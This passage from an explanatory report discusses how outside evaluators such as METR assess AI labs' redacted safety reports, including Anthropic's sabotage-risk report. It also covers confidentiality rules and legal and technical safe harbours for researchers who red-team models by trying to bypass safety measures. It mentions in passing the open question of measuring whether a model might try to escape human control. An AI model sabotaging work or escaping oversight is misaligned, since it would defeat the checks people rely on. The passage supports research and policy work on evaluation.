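Evaluators can partly make up for this by judging the redactions. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6. METR read the unredacted version and assessed the cuts by four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were good. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from another report and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions rest on evidence that readers cannot see.

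The public still has to take METR's word for what that evidence shows. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements that outsiders can't check. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so even a careful evaluator could misread private evidence. In an established field such as financial auditing, readers can assume that another auditor would apply the same rules.

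Confidentiality also limits what evaluators can learn from each other. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Labs would be unlikely to give METR access without such rules. But if two METR researchers found the same fault in two labs' unreleased models, the rules might prevent them from telling each other, and neither lab would learn that the other's model had the same fault.

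### Researchers without a contract

Most academics and small startups have neither Forum membership nor a contract with a lab. They have signed no NDA, so they can publish what they find in released models without asking anyone, but the terms of service still bind them. OpenAI's terms, for example, have forbidden users to bypass its safety measures, but researchers have to try bypassing them to test whether they work.

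In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people who test a company's models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend their accounts for this work. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

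The second promise matters because a company can end a study without going to court, by closing the researcher's account. Companies detect misuse partly with automated systems, and a researcher who sends a model hundreds of dangerous-looking requests resembles a criminal. A researcher who loses an account halfway through may have to abandon the study, and may avoid the subject next time.

One objection is that criminals could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted organisations could vouch for people before they start, and that researchers who lost their accounts could appeal. Vetting through universities would be easiest for academics. New startups and independent researchers, who have the least money to fight a lawsuit, might struggle to find anyone to vouch for them.

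Companies have taken up the idea only in part. By the time of the proposal, OpenAI had extended its existing promise to security researchers to cover some research on model safety. Anthropic and Meta also had safe harbours for security research, but they reserved the right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith, so a researcher about to publish an embarrassing result can't put much trust in them.

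In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Companies that use it don't have to write their own, and researchers don't have to interpret a different policy for each of those companies' models. But adoption is voluntary, and a company's safe harbour does not bind prosecutors.

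A safe harbour also doesn't give anyone access to a company's unreleased models. An academic with full legal protection could show that a public model helps users make weapons, but could not study the internal models that Transluce will test but cannot write about.
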